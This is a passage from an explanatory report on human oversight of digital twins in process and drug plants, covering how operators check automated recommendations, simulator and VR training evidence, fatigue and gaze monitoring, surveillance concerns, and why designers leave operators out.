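Checking every recommendation takes about 16 minutes a day, which is trivial compared with these losses. An operator with less time can check only the riskiest recommendations, which catches twice as many errors as checking 30% at random and takes a third of the time. A few random checks are still worthwhile because a drifting thermometer can lead to bad recommendations even under familiar conditions.

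The answer changes again when missed errors can injure people. If one missed error in 1,000 causes an injury, an operator who misses 14 a year would see an injury about once in 71 years. Sparse checking would seem safe to that operator, yet 100 such plants would have 1.4 injuries a year between them. Checking everything would reduce this, but an operator who catches 90% of the errors examined would still miss two a year. A plant with this kind of hazard needs an automatic trip or another independent safeguard, however conscientious its operators are.

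The same reasoning applies to the life-support experiment, whose verification score counts every skipped reading as a lapse, although skipping some can be reasonable when an aid has proved reliable. But the students who saw no misses in training had seen only 21 correct diagnoses before the wrong one, a record compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate as high as 13%. An operator who has seen thousands of correct recommendations has much more reason to skip checks, at least while the process and the model stay the same.

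### Countermeasures and their costs

One countermeasure is to withhold the twin's advice until the operator has decided what to do. Bainbridge writes that people who follow advice get no practice at thinking and react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves. Deciding first could therefore help with bias, awareness and skill.

This measure also takes time. At six minutes per decision, applying it to all 2,000 recommendations would take 200 hours a year, or 20 hours if it were applied to one in ten. The evidence for it is indirect, and people who have committed to an answer may defend it even when the twin is right.

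To keep operators skilled with the controls, Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual running in each shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impossible. Twenty minutes a shift adds up to 60 hours of practice a year for an operator who works 180 shifts. A slow process with wide limits is the best place to start, because mistakes there do little harm. In a drug plant, the approved procedure may not allow manual running. Operators also learn little about diagnosing faults from manual running, since the equipment will usually be working properly while they practice.

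Some researchers want software to choose when to hand work back. Zhang, Yin and Wang (2017), in *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition*, recorded brain and heart signals from seven graduate students who were running a version of the life-support simulation. Their program used these signals to sort mental load into five levels, with about 80% accuracy. When they simulated a system that moved tasks between person and computer according to the load, overall performance improved.

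They also cite an experiment with 27 people in which adaptive task changes led to better performance than fixed tasks. But in another experiment, a flight simulation, frequent changes could increase workload. With a new estimate every ten seconds, 80% accuracy means about 72 wrong estimates an hour, so a system that acted on every estimate would keep interrupting people unnecessarily. A fixed timetable is cruder, but operators can plan around it and don't have to wear electrodes.

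Planted faults have better experimental support, at least in training, but they are riskier in normal production. Bainbridge warns against artificially raising the computer's failure rate, because operators will then stop trusting it. If a plant added 20 false recommendations a year to the 20 real errors in the example, the twin would seem wrong twice as often as it is. The plant would have to tell the operator about each test immediately afterwards, leave tests out of the twin's published error rate, and prevent planted recommendations from ever reaching the controller. Operators would also have to treat every suspicious recommendation as a real error rather than a test, because some of them will be real.

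Planted faults can also measure how well people are checking. *The extended hollowed mind* proposes recording how often people correct deliberately flawed AI suggestions and how much time and effort they put into checking. If an operator catches 14 of 20 planted faults, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, so a plant would learn more by combining the results of a whole crew than by ranking individuals.

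Showing the twin's confidence beside its advice is cheaper than any of these measures, but the evidence for it is mixed. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested an imperfect aid in a simplified task of steering a ship to avoid collisions. People followed the aid more and performed better when they were told beforehand which features of the situation it took into account. Showing its confidence with each recommendation brought no benefit. In a plant, the twin's confidence figure can also be high when its advice is wrong, for example because it relies on a drifting thermometer.

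In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that displays showing what the automation is doing helped people work with automation of individual components. They did not find the same benefit for automation that carried out procedures. A twin that adjusts one valve may therefore be much easier to supervise through a display than one that runs a whole startup procedure.

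Designers can also make failures easier to notice. Bainbridge points out that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it, as the cooling valve did in the bioreactor, and she recommends that the automation also monitor for unusual movements. The operator would still have to know how to respond to a warning. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because it gives people the least practice.

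## Training operators and measuring what they understand

Operators who rarely run a process by hand can practise on a simulator, where their mistakes harm nobody. An operator training simulator combines a dynamic model of the process, a copy of the plant's control system and a station for the instructor. The model calculates how temperatures, flows and levels change over time. The copied control system uses these values as sensor readings, runs the plant's control logic and shows the usual screens. When the trainee moves a valve on the screen, the model receives the new position and calculates the effect.

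The instructor recreates the failing cooling pump by reducing its flow 2% a minute without telling the trainee. The control system opens the cooling valve to compensate, as it would in the plant, and the trainee has to notice the problem. The instructor can freeze the exercise to ask what will happen next, go back five minutes so the trainee can try another remedy, or add a faulty thermometer. The simulator can skip the quiet days of a batch, but the disturbance should run at normal speed because trainees need to learn how long a remedy takes to work.

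Practice is valuable because people who know a procedure may be unable to carry it out under pressure. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reports that industry investigations repeatedly find this problem. It describes a company that trains its control-room staff for emergencies on a cloud-hosted virtual plant.

### Reusing the live twin's model

A plant with a digital twin can train operators on it instead of paying to build a separate model. Trainees can practise on a model that matches the current plant, including recent changes such as a new pump. An instructor can also load data from a real disturbance and let the trainee take over at the point where the operator on shift had to make a decision.

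*Digital Twin-Based Active Learning for Industrial Process Control and Supervision* describes a teaching system for a production line with grading, roasting and peeling machines. Students work in a 3D model that exchanges data with a PLC and an operator screen. They can practise handling emergency shutdowns and failed sensors or actuators (the devices that move valves and other parts).

A model that works well in a live twin may be much less accurate in a simulator, because the live twin keeps correcting its estimates against measurements and the simulator has no real tank to measure. In the earlier example, a tank warmed by 0.02 °C a step for a reason missing from the model. With K at 0.2, the live twin's estimate stayed within 0.08 °C of the true temperature. Without those corrections, a simulator's estimate would be 2 °C below the real tank's temperature after 100 steps.

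Trainees can learn such errors as facts about the plant. Suppose the model predicts that the temperature will stop rising two minutes after a cut in the feed, but the real tank takes six. An operator who has practised on the model may decide after three minutes that the diagnosis was wrong, restore the feed and make the overheating worse. The model is most likely to be wrong about faults, because engineers fit it mostly to data from ordinary batches.

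Practising with the twin's advice can also mislead trainees. If the same model simulates the plant and generates the advice, the advice will nearly always be right, because the model is predicting its own behaviour. Trainees then overestimate the twin's reliability and get no practice at catching its mistakes. The instructor can avoid this by changing the simulated plant but not the model that generates the advice, for example by making a cooling surface transfer 15% less heat. Engineers can also test the simulator against recordings of real disturbances that they did not use to build the model, and tell trainees which exercises go beyond those recordings.

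### What virtual reality teaches

Most training simulators reproduce a control room on flat screens. Virtual reality (VR) can also reproduce the plant floor, where a trainee wearing a headset opens valves and connects hoses. Evaluations of VR measure several outcomes, and a good result on one is weak evidence for the others.

| Outcome | How a plant could test it for the failing cooling pump |
|---|---|
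| Enjoyment | Ask whether the exercise was engaging |
| Knowledge | Ask what it means when the cooling valve is nearly fully open |
| Performance on real equipment | Have the trainee take manual control of a real tank filled with water |
| Retention | Repeat the other tests six months later, without warning |

Enjoyment is the easiest result of training to measure. *Virtual reality-based bioreactor digital twin for operator training* (Hassan, Montague and colleagues, 2024) describes a VR simulator in which trainees set up and run a bioreactor and deal with rare events. A model of the process calculates the effects of their decisions, and the system reports how well they responded. The National Horizons Centre in Britain has used it to train people in biosciences. A short questionnaire could show whether trainees enjoyed the simulator, and people are more likely to use one they enjoy. But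 their answers wouldn't show whether they could run a real bioreactor any better afterwards.

In a trial at the drug company GSK, Matthieu Poyade and colleagues taught people to unload ammonia, either in VR or with a video of slides. The VR group felt more confident about doing the task alone, but the groups' scores on a test of six open questions did not differ significantly. DCHAS's *Psychological Evaluation of Virtual Reality Applied to Safety Training* (2022) reproduces these results with comments from a journal club on chemical safety. Some commenters found the results alarming, since confidence without extra knowledge could cause accidents. Others suggested that the VR group might have gained practical skill that a written test would miss. The trial can't settle this, because it did not test anyone on the real task.

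Wismer, Cordoba and colleagues (2021), in *Immersive Virtual Reality as a Competitive Training Strategy for the Biopharma Industry*, randomly assigned trainee operators to learn pH calibration by reading a 20-page procedure, working through it in VR, or practising in a real laboratory. Calibration means checking a meter against known liquids and adjusting it so that it measures acidity correctly. The trainees were then tested on real equipment. Busch (2021), in *Virtual reality may replace real-life training*, quotes Wismer as saying that VR was 79% as effective as real-life training for practical skills. For theoretical knowledge, VR was nearly as effective as real-life training, and reading the procedure was the least effective of the three.

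Labster, which helped develop the simulation, says VR is "as efficient and engaging as traditional training", but that overstates how well it teaches practical skills. If the 79% is a ratio of average scores, VR trainees got about 16 steps right for every 20 the other group got right. Whether that is good enough depends on which steps they miss. A sensible plant would replace the manual with VR and follow it with a short session on a real meter. Wismer also told Busch that simulations on ordinary computers seem almost as good as VR, so the plant might not need headsets.

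Other research supports combining simulations with hands-on training. According to *Reforming pedagogy in biotechnology pharmaceutics education*, simulations work best when they require students to make decisions and when teachers combine them with hands-on work. *A Novel Macro-Level Model in Evaluating Health and Safety Training* cites a review of 78 studies of industrial VR training, which found that physical training sometimes did better, especially when the VR lacked a realistic sense of touch or overloaded the trainee.

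The closest evidence from process plants comes from a doctoral thesis, *Effectiveness of Immersive Learning Technologies for Training of Operators*. It compared VR with hands-on training in a pilot plant for apprentices in Germany and Belgium, and concluded that knowledge gained in VR transfers to real operations. In a separate study, 164 operators and apprentices from three countries worked through a procedure on a virtual reactor that took about an hour. People of all ages could complete it, but those under 40 were faster and made fewer mistakes. They may simply have been better at using VR, so a plant that judged competence by VR scores alone could underrate its older operators.

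### Averages across many studies, and what they leave out

Scorgie et al. (2024) combined studies that compared VR with traditional safety training. They used Hedges' g, a measure that puts tests with different scales on a common footing. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it is

g = (average score with VR − average score with traditional training) / standard deviation of the scores

VR training had an effect size (g) of 0.64 over traditional training for knowledge, across 13 studies, and 0.84 for retention, across eight. If scores are normally distributed, the average VR trainee scored higher than about 74% of people with traditional training on knowledge and about 80% on retention.

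The results behind these averages vary widely. Scorgie et al. estimate a 19% chance that traditional training would teach more, and an 18% chance that people would remember more of it. The average for retention is probably too high, because a statistical test found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results. Only two of the 19 papers with retention tests measured it after more than four weeks, whereas an operator may need to remember an emergency procedure for years. Half of the wider set of 52 papers covered construction or fire safety, and tasks such as using a fire extinguisher have little in common with supervising a reactor.

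The benefit also depends on what VR replaces. *Fire safety training for workers* reports larger gains over manuals and lectures than over video or desktop training. *Virtual Reality in Manufacturing Education* (2025) describes a study in which people learned to use a micrometer, a tool for measuring small distances. For long-term retention, VR was better than text but no better than video.

Recent trials still tend to measure performance inside the simulation. *Boosting Safety Protocol Compliance with Eye-Tracking in Chemical Plants* (Xia, Zhao and Song, 2025) compared VR training with the same training plus live feedback on where trainees looked. When trainees looked away from a mixture ratio or a warning signal, the system directed their eyes back to it. The feedback group reacted 25% faster and made 30% fewer errors. The prompts helped during the exercise, but trainees will not have them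 in the plant and may have learned to wait for them. A further test without the feedback would show whether trainees still check ratios and warnings on their own.

Another recent project, *Develop and pilot a virtual reality–based bioreactor* (2026), piloted a virtual 30-litre bioreactor in university laboratory courses to assess whether it was feasible to use. Health care researchers have gone further and studied whether virtual reality training carries over to the job. *Does Virtual Reality Training Translate into Real-world Infection Prevention and Control Practice?* found consistent gains in knowledge and simulated skill, but less consistent evidence that staff changed what they did at work.

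Operators also have to apply what they learn to faults that no exercise included. VR may be weaker here, since *Seeing through the virtual reality* cites a meta-analysis in which VR helped people remember material more than it helped them use it in new situations. The paper also cites individual experiments with conflicting results on this. Operators in *Benefits and impact of emergency training in a VR environment* valued the chance to make mistakes safely, but some doubted that VR could reproduce the stress of a real emergency.

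### The same score with a different strategy

People can work differently in virtual and real settings and still get equal results. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026), 28 people worked with patrolling robots to protect computer servers from intruders and overheating. Half worked in real university buildings, and half worked on a screen in a virtual copy with the same layout, robots and walking speeds.

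The groups did not differ significantly in performance, trust or situation awareness. But people in the real buildings mostly stayed in the monitoring room, while those in the virtual ones patrolled more often. The real setting was more physically demanding but less mentally demanding than the virtual one. In the real buildings, people's trust in the robots relied on being near them, and people preferred to confirm an alert with their own eyes. In the virtual setting, people trusted the robots because the alerts had been accurate.

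With 14 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only very large differences in performance, so it doesn't show that the two settings were equivalent. The task was also quite different from plant work. But the differences in strategy matter for training. A trainee who can visit a virtual pump by pressing a key may learn to check it often, then stop checking when each visit means putting on protective clothing and climbing stairs. An instructor who looked only at the final scores would miss this. The plant could have trainees do part of each exercise on the real floor, with the equipment safely shut down.

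### Deciding who needs which training

Training everybody in everything wastes time, so some plants use a competency matrix, a table that sets the skills each job requires against the skills each person has. An operator who can already calibrate a pH meter skips that course and spends the time on something else. Suppose the full theory training takes 137 hours and an operator needs only 55 of them. The matrix then cuts that operator's training by 60%:

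(137 − 55) / 137 = 0.60

That would be a large saving, but only if the operator has the skills recorded in the matrix. An operator certified five years ago may no longer have them, so a plant that relies on the matrix needs to measure what its operators can do now.

### What logs, eyes and brain waves measure

A simulator records every action automatically, so its logs are the easiest evidence to collect. *Laboratory performance prediction using virtual reality behaviometrics* (Wismer, Soares and colleagues, 2022) tested whether behaviour in the pH simulation could distinguish experts from novices. The participants were 55 employees of a drug company and 24 first-year students. A model classified 77% of them correctly using only two measures: their score on questions built into the exercise, and how often they interacted with virtual objects during practical tasks. Experts had higher scores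 and fewer interactions.

Labelling everyone an expert would have been right about 61% of the time, so the logs improved the classification, but not enough to judge whether an individual is competent. The researchers sorted people into experts and novices using a questionnaire about their knowledge, training and job, and some people may have overrated themselves.

The 24 students provided a better test, because they then calibrated a real meter while specialists scored them on 21 steps. Those with fewer interactions in VR tended to do better, probably because they relied less on trial and error. This link needs confirmation in a larger group, because the researchers compared eight measures with performance. Even if none were truly related to it, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one would look significant. The students' scores on the built-in questions predicted their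 results on a written test but not their performance with the meter, which is a good reason to test knowledge and practical skill separately.

Logs record what people did but not what they looked at beforehand. An eye tracker fills this gap by shining infrared light on the eye and calculating the direction of gaze from the reflection. Researchers divide the screen into areas and count how often the eyes move from one to another:

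share of valve-to-trend movements = movements from valve control to trend display / all movements between areas

In *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators' performance in process industries*, Balaji, Shahab and colleagues (2023) explain that experts often move their gaze between the variables affected by a disturbance and the display of their trends. This lets them see where the process is going and whether an action is working. Novices have different gaze patterns. The difference can be measured by comparing the share of gaze movements that go from one item to another, which is 20% if 12 of 60 movements go from the valve control to the trend display. An instructor could use the difference to show a trainee what to watch. The paper cites evidence from air traffic control and surgery that novices perform better when they can follow an expert's gaze.

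The life-support experiment described earlier showed that people can look at the right place without understanding what they see. An instructor can learn more by freezing the simulator after a trainee looks at the trend and asking the trainee what it means.

Brain-wave measures have a different use, which is to estimate mental load. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. As a task gets harder, slow theta waves near the front of the head usually grow stronger and alpha waves near the back usually weaken. The program by Zhang, Yin and Wang described earlier relied partly on brain signals to estimate the mental load of seven graduate students.

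EEG measures mental effort. A trainee whose effort is low while the tank recovers is probably skilled, but one whose effort is low while the tank overheats may not have noticed the problem. EEG can therefore add to a record of performance but cannot replace it. Seven students are also too few to show that a program would work for a plant's whole staff.

### A simulated operator

A human digital twin is a computer model of a person. Balaji and colleagues built one of a control-room operator in ACT-R, a widely used theory of human thinking that also exists as software. ACT-R stores facts in one memory and skills in another, with the skills written as if-then rules such as "if an alarm sounds, look at the alarm panel". When a rule applies, it can move the simulated eyes, recall a fact or operate a valve.

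The simulated operator has 48 rules and supervises a reactor and a distillation column. When an alarm sounds, it finds the affected variable, opens its trend and tries to recall what worked before. If it remembers nothing useful, it moves a valve slightly and watches the result. Rewards make it more likely to repeat correct actions, and penalties make it less likely to repeat wrong ones. If it fails to control the disturbance within two minutes, the plant shuts down.

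The model also has settings for personal style. One determines how boldly it moves a valve, and another how far inside the safe limits it wants the process to be:

safety margin = α × (upper limit − lower limit)

With limits of 36 and 38 °C and α at 0.1, the margin is 0.2 °C, so the simulated operator would keep cooling an overheated tank until it reached 37.8 °C. A more cautious operator, with α at 0.3, would continue to 37.4 °C.

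The model succeeded in 350 of 426 trials. Balaji and colleagues then compared its gaze with that of people who had done 110 similar tasks (the paper reports 10 people in one place and 11 in another). Both the model and the people looked back and forth between the valve control and the trend more often while correcting a disturbance than while diagnosing it. The researchers conclude that the model accurately replicates human behaviour.

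That conclusion goes too far. The researchers wrote rules that make the model open the trend and read it, so some similarity to people who do the same is unsurprising. When the model failed a task, its gaze still followed the pattern of people who succeeded, although it looked at the relevant areas less often. A matching gaze pattern is therefore weak evidence that an operator, simulated or real, knows what to do. The human participants had also read instructions naming the disturbance and the correct action, so their gaze may not resemble that of an operator diagnosing an unknown fault.

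Engineers could still use the model to design exercises, by running it through thousands of disturbances and having people practise the ones it handles badly. However, the model covers only one fault at a time, and nobody has shown that it can predict which mistake a particular person will make. *Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0* discusses connecting VR training to a twin of the worker, so that the exercises suit the individual. The twin would have to represent that individual well, which is much harder than matching an average gaze pattern.

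### Monitoring operators on shift

Researchers also want to use these instruments during production. Balaji and colleagues suggest that a human digital twin could predict whether an operator will cope with a disturbance and offer cues if not, but they have not tested this. More of the recent work concerns fatigue, which slows reactions and impairs decisions. This work is still at an early stage, as two systems from 2026 show.

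*Real-Time Physiological Fatigue Prediction for Human–Robot Collaborative Manufacturing* (Urrea, 2026) presents a design for sensors worn by people who assemble products beside a robot. The sensors would measure muscle activity, movement and grip force, and a neural network would sort each 30 seconds of data into one of three levels of fatigue. The network was 89.3% accurate and gave about 12 minutes' warning of severe fatigue. Reassigning tasks after a warning cut the peak load on the shoulder by 43% and output by 6%.

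Urrea simulated 24 workers for eight eight-hour shifts each, a total of 1,536 hours, and warns that the figures may not hold for real people. A mathematical model determined each worker's fatigue level and generated the sensor signals from it, so the 89.3% measures how well the network recovered those fatigue levels. The simulation is a reasonable way to compare networks and check that they are fast enough, but it models muscle fatigue, which is a minor problem for someone watching screens.

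Accuracy will probably be lower in real factories. Urrea cites typical losses of 5 to 10% when such systems leave the laboratory, because of sweat, knocks and electrical interference. Even at 89.3% accuracy, a system that judged each 30 seconds separately would make about 103 wrong judgements in an eight-hour shift, so it would have to combine many judgements before warning anyone. Urrea also cites some field evidence from Mohapatra and colleagues, who fitted soft sensors to 43 workers laying up composite materials and assembling wiring, and predicted how hard the workers would rate their effort.

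The other system changes a robot's behaviour when its operator tires. In *Predictive fatigue-aware human-robot collaboration*, Goonetilleke and Khalid (2026) calculate a fatigue score from blinking, eye closure and jerky hand movements. As the score rises, the robot slows down, then asks for confirmation before it acts, and finally locks. Separately, the system slows or stops the robot if the operator's pupils widen by more than 15% above their recent average, which it treats as a sign of sudden stress.

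The study had one participant, and the eye tracker malfunctioned. The researchers therefore sent the system simulated signals of fatigue and stress to check that the robot responded correctly. This did not test whether the system can recognise a tired person. Pupils also widen in dim light, so an operator who turned away from a bright window might trigger the stress response. Goonetilleke and Khalid state that their functions are not certified safety functions, so a plant would still need its ordinary protective stops.

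Locking the equipment is a questionable response. It may be right for a robot arm that can sit idle, but a chemical process keeps running, and locking out a tired operator during an alarm flood could leave nobody in charge. Calling a second operator would be safer.

### Intrusion, surveillance and weak evidence

Many operators would object to wearing sensors for a whole shift. Goonetilleke and Khalid point out that body-worn equipment can restrict the hands and make it slower to change places with a colleague. A plant could use fewer sensors. In Urrea's simulation, a version with four sensors had a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, compared with 87.1% for the full set of 18. Three pieces of contextual information that required no sensor contributed 5 percentage points. A plant could also limit eye trackers and electrodes to the training room, where people wear them for an hour and get something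 useful in return.

Surveillance is a more serious objection, because data collected for training can reveal much more than skill. Wismer and colleagues note that the way people use a mouse or keyboard can identify them and give clues to their gender, emotions and stress. So removing names from a log may not make it anonymous. Wismer and colleagues also favour "stealth" assessment, in which trainees do not notice what the software is measuring, because people who can predict a test may learn only what they need to pass it.

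The concern about learning is fair, but it does not justify keeping the assessment itself secret, because an employer can tell trainees that the software records and scores their actions without saying which actions count most. Secret monitoring would also damage training if workers found out, since a simulator is useful largely because people can make mistakes there and admit what they don't understand. To keep trainees willing to do both, the plant can show individual results only to the trainee and the instructor, give managers only crew averages, delete the raw recordings after a fixed time, and keep all of the data out of disciplinary cases. In many countries the law sets further limits.

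The strongest objection is that the measurements are not yet good enough for decisions about individuals. None of the systems described here has been shown to identify an operator who is about to make a dangerous mistake in a working plant. Supporters can reasonably reply that an instructor's opinion is also unreliable, and that software applies the same standard to everyone. But an operator can argue with an instructor, who can explain the judgement and change it. A plant that uses these measures should give operators a similar chance to challenge a result, for example by letting anyone with a poor score repeat the task on real equipment in front of a person.

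A fatigue monitor can also rate a tired operator as fresh, and a manager who relies on it may ask that operator to stay another four hours. Limits on working hours should therefore apply whatever the monitor shows. At Texas City, the company could have seen from the shift schedule alone that some operators were working too many days without a break.

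## Why operators are left out of the design, and how they can be included

Training teaches operators to work with a twin that others have already designed. Many of the problems in earlier sections, such as forecasts without a range or advice that nobody can check, are easier to prevent during design. To prevent them, designers need to know how operators work, but reviews of the field suggest that few of them find out.

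### How often operators appear in the research

Most published digital twins in biological drug manufacturing are prototypes without live data. Shahab and colleagues found that work in this field centres on building models, measuring the process and controlling it. They concluded, from informed judgement rather than a count, that these studies often overlook operators.

For *Current Trends in Digital Twin Development, Maintenance, and Operation*, Muctadir, Manrique Negrin and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who develop, maintain or use digital twins, ten from industry and nine from universities. Two explicitly called people part of the twin. The other 17 may not have disagreed, because none of the 21 prepared questions was about the people who use the twin. Some interviewees also described people doing essential work. Three had worked on twins with no direct link to the machine, so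 somebody transferred the data by hand, and two said that a person had to turn the twin's output into action.

*Review of Digital Twin-based Interaction in Smart Manufacturing* (2021) covers research up to January 2020. Of the 124 papers the reviewers read in full, 23 dealt with interaction between people and twins, and 12 of those presented only a concept. In ten of the 23, the person only received information. The reviewers sorted the applications into production planning, maintenance, robots that work beside people, and remote control of robot arms, with no category for supervising a chemical process from a control room. They also noticed that the more decisions a twin made, the more the person's job was reduced to carrying them out.

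Research on human factors in manufacturing twins mostly concerns workers' bodies. *Digital Twin and Human Factors in manufacturing and logistics systems* (Berti and Finco, 2022) reviews 35 papers, 30 of which deal with assembly or materials handling. A typical paper is about whether a worker's posture will cause an injury, not whether the worker can tell that a model is wrong. The review's search terms partly explain this focus, since they included "ergonomic" and "worker safety" but nothing about supervision.

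The most recent review, *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems* (Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza, 2026), classified the abstracts of 156 earlier reviews from many industries. Human factors were among the less common challenges. The most common remedy was "Governance, Ethics, and Human Oversight", but this category also includes regulatory compliance, ethical guidelines and audit records, so a review could fall into it without mentioning an operator.

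### More papers about people, few tests with them

Research interest in people is growing, much of it under the heading of Industry 5.0, the European Commission's term for manufacturing that puts workers' well-being, sustainability and resilience alongside productivity. In *Towards a Human-Centric Digital Twin for Human–Machine Collaboration*, Krupas, Kajati and colleagues (2024) found 422 publications that linked digital twins with people or Industry 5.0. They compared 20 reviews, more than half of them published since 2023, and still concluded that researchers overlook the importance of human involvement.

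Some of this growth has little to do with operators. Asad, Khan and colleagues (2023) selected 119 papers for *Human-Centric Digital Twins in Industry* because the human element was important in them, but the keywords "human-centricity" and "human-centered design" occurred only six times. Keywords are a crude measure, since a paper on working beside a robot may use the keyword "human-robot interaction" instead.

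A bigger problem is that "human-centred" often describes a twin *of* the worker, built from motion sensors, heart rate or brain signals. Such a twin might protect the worker from back injury, but the worker may have had no say in its design. Asad and colleagues cite a figure that over 95% of twins represent equipment or factories, not people. This is poor evidence that designers neglect operators, because a twin of a bioreactor can serve its operator well without modelling the operator.

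*Human-in-Loop* (2023), a review of smart manufacturing, points out that "human in the loop" can also mean an operator who only signs off a result or sets limits for an algorithm. The review does not count such an operator as fully in the loop.

Some projects do test their systems with workers. In a case study at an Italian furniture plant, Modoni and Sacco (2023), in *A Human Digital-Twin-Based Framework Driving Human Centricity towards Industry 5.0*, had 30 workers carry out six assembly tasks using both paper manuals and an augmented-reality app that drew on twins of the machines and the workers. Both very experienced and moderately experienced workers were faster and made fewer mistakes with the app. This is good evidence for personalised instructions, but the trial did not test whether workers would notice an incorrect instruction.

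Berti and Finco found a case study or practical application in 30 of the 35 papers they reviewed, though several of these took place in laboratories. Shahab and colleagues describe an experiment on predictive maintenance in which people decided faster and trusted the system more when it explained its choices, but neither the speed nor the trust shows that they decided correctly.

Shahab and colleagues summarise a study of battery faults, which is the closest any of these reviews comes to a test of oversight. Explaining the model's predictions did not win the operators' trust, because they often saw that the predictions did not match the battery's real condition. Shahab and colleagues suggest that the operators may not have known the model's limits, and want longer studies to see whether trust grows. But the operators may have been right about the mismatch. If so, they had found a fault in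 the model, which should be fixed before anyone tries to raise their trust.

### What causes the omission

None of these reviews asked developers why they leave operators out, so every explanation is partly an inference. The best-documented explanation is that developers judge a twin by how closely it matches the original. Of the 19 people Muctadir and colleagues interviewed, 13 validated their twins by comparing their behaviour with the original's. Three used formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets a specification, and some ran software tests. The study lists no user tests among the validation techniques.

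A plant needs an accurate model, but if it chooses a digital twin on accuracy alone, it can pick the wrong one. In this invented example, two twins each make 1,000 recommendations, and operators wrongly reject about 1% of the correct ones. Twin B is less accurate than Twin A, but it shows the measurements behind its advice, so operators catch more of its mistakes.

| | Twin A | Twin B |
|---|---|---|
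| Right recommendations | 980 | 960 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong ones that operators catch | 4 | 30 |
| Wrong ones that operators follow | 16 | 10 |
| Right ones that operators reject | 10 | 10 |
| Bad decisions in total | 26 | 20 |

A developer who measured only accuracy would choose Twin A and never learn that it leads to more bad decisions.

Definitions of digital twins may also contribute to operators being left out. One widely used model of a twin has five parts: the physical thing, the virtual one, the data, the services and the connections between them. It does not include people, and some of the interviewees wanted to add them. Modoni and Sacco write that an early motive for building twins was to have a system that could decide on corrections and apply them without human intervention. It is an inference that these definitions affect design, and any effect is probably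 modest, because teams can talk to operators whichever definition they use.

A stronger explanation is that many digital twins are prototypes, which is well documented at least for biological drugs. An unbuilt plant has no operators to consult, but engineers can usually find some at a similar plant nearby. Prototypes also tend to become the working twin, which then keeps the choices that engineers made without operators.

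The claim that the professions work apart is mostly an inference. Muctadir and colleagues note that their interviewees came mostly from computer science and that developers often picked tools they already knew, whereas people who study attention and error tend to train in psychology or ergonomics. However, the interviewers recruited mainly through their own network of Dutch universities and high-tech companies, so the sample may not represent the field.

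Shahab and colleagues list vendors' "black-box" products, limited computing power and the rules of good manufacturing practice among the barriers to explainable algorithms. Closed software may also keep operators out of the design, because a plant that cannot change a vendor's screen has less reason to ask them about it, but this is an inference. It cannot be the whole explanation, since seven of the nine industrial interviewees who discussed their tools for linking models preferred to build their own.

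The cost of revalidation probably matters most in drug plants. A change to a validated system can require another round of tests, which is one reason adaptive displays remain rare. Shahab and colleagues add that most companies instead train everyone to use the standard interface. The training then has to cover how to deal with flaws in the design.

Late testing makes such flaws more likely to survive. By the time operators first see the twin, the engineers have settled what the model calculates, and only labels and colours are still easy to change. If an operator then asks to see how far open the cooling valve should be, and the model does not calculate that, it is too late to add it. No review measured how late these tests usually come, but many concepts and prototypes had no trial at all, which suggests that many projects never reach one.

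Managers also have little evidence to consider. Berti and Finco found no paper that calculated the return on investing in a twin for workers' safety and ergonomics. The budget includes the hours that operators spend away from their shifts but not the accidents those hours might prevent.

### The case for designing people out

Some engineers would reply that the design leaves operators out on purpose, to prevent human error. If human error causes half of all deviations, as in the industry survey mentioned earlier, it would cost a plant with 100 deviations a year between $1.25 million and $2.75 million at the industry's average cost per deviation. The 15 million ruined vaccine doses at Emergent BioSolutions cost far more, and the company's share price fell by 37%.

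One argument for leaving operators out is that machines do not get tired, skip a line in a procedure or confuse two containers, and that people can make a good system worse. In the Siemens inspection trial, workers who saw only the AI's score were less accurate than the AI alone. On this view, money for interfaces and operator trials would be better spent on making operators unnecessary.

This is right for many individual tasks. A scanner that rejects the wrong ingredient is more reliable than a sign telling people to check the label. But the figure of one half is weak support for removing the people who supervise a process.

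One reason is that investigators assign the category "human error" afterwards. Suppose a technician opens the wrong valve because two valves have nearly identical labels and the new procedure arrived that morning. The investigator could record human error, bad labelling or late training. Shahab and colleagues' own account of the industry suggests such cases are common. An average drug company has about 1,250 mandatory operating procedures, many of them unclear, and often issues them just before staff need them. Staff at one large company spend 3.5 million hours a year reading procedures and retain about 10% of what they learn. If the plant replaced the technician with a machine, someone would have to program it from the same unclear procedure.

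The survey figure also leaves out how many steps people and machines each carry out, so it doesn't show which of them causes more deviations per step. If people carried out 90% of the steps in a plant and machines 10%, and each group caused half of the deviations, machines would cause nine times as many deviations per step as people. The opposite would be true if the shares of steps were reversed.

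Nor does it count the deviations that operators prevent, which leave few records. Removing the operators reduces the total only if

deviations they cause > deviations they catch × share that automation would miss

Suppose an operator crew causes 50 deviations a year and catches 200. The crew is worth keeping unless automation would catch more than 150 of those 200.

The Emergent case is also a poor argument for automation. Emergent made vaccines for both Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca at its Baltimore plant, and material from the AstraZeneca vaccine contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's. US inspectors later criticised the building, the staff's training and the company's investigation. Staff made mistakes, but they could mix up the two products only because managers had put both in one plant. The US government had AstraZeneca's production moved elsewhere, which removed that hazard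 without removing the staff. A digital twin that tracked temperature and cell growth might have missed the contamination, because contamination does not always affect either.

Shahab and colleagues also note that accidents involving human error persist in industries with advanced automation. Automation shifts some of the mistakes to the people who configure and maintain the system and, as Bainbridge argued, leaves operators with the hardest work. Even if a plant automates the steps where people often make mistakes, it still needs to design the twin for whoever supervises it.

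### Starting from the operator's decisions

The first step is cognitive task analysis, a method for finding out what people notice, think and decide while they work. A written procedure shows only what they should do. Shahab and colleagues cite research in which operators facing a disturbance identified it, set a goal, formed a hypothesis about the cause, and dropped the hypothesis if the results didn't fit. The analyst has to find out what information operators need for each of these steps.

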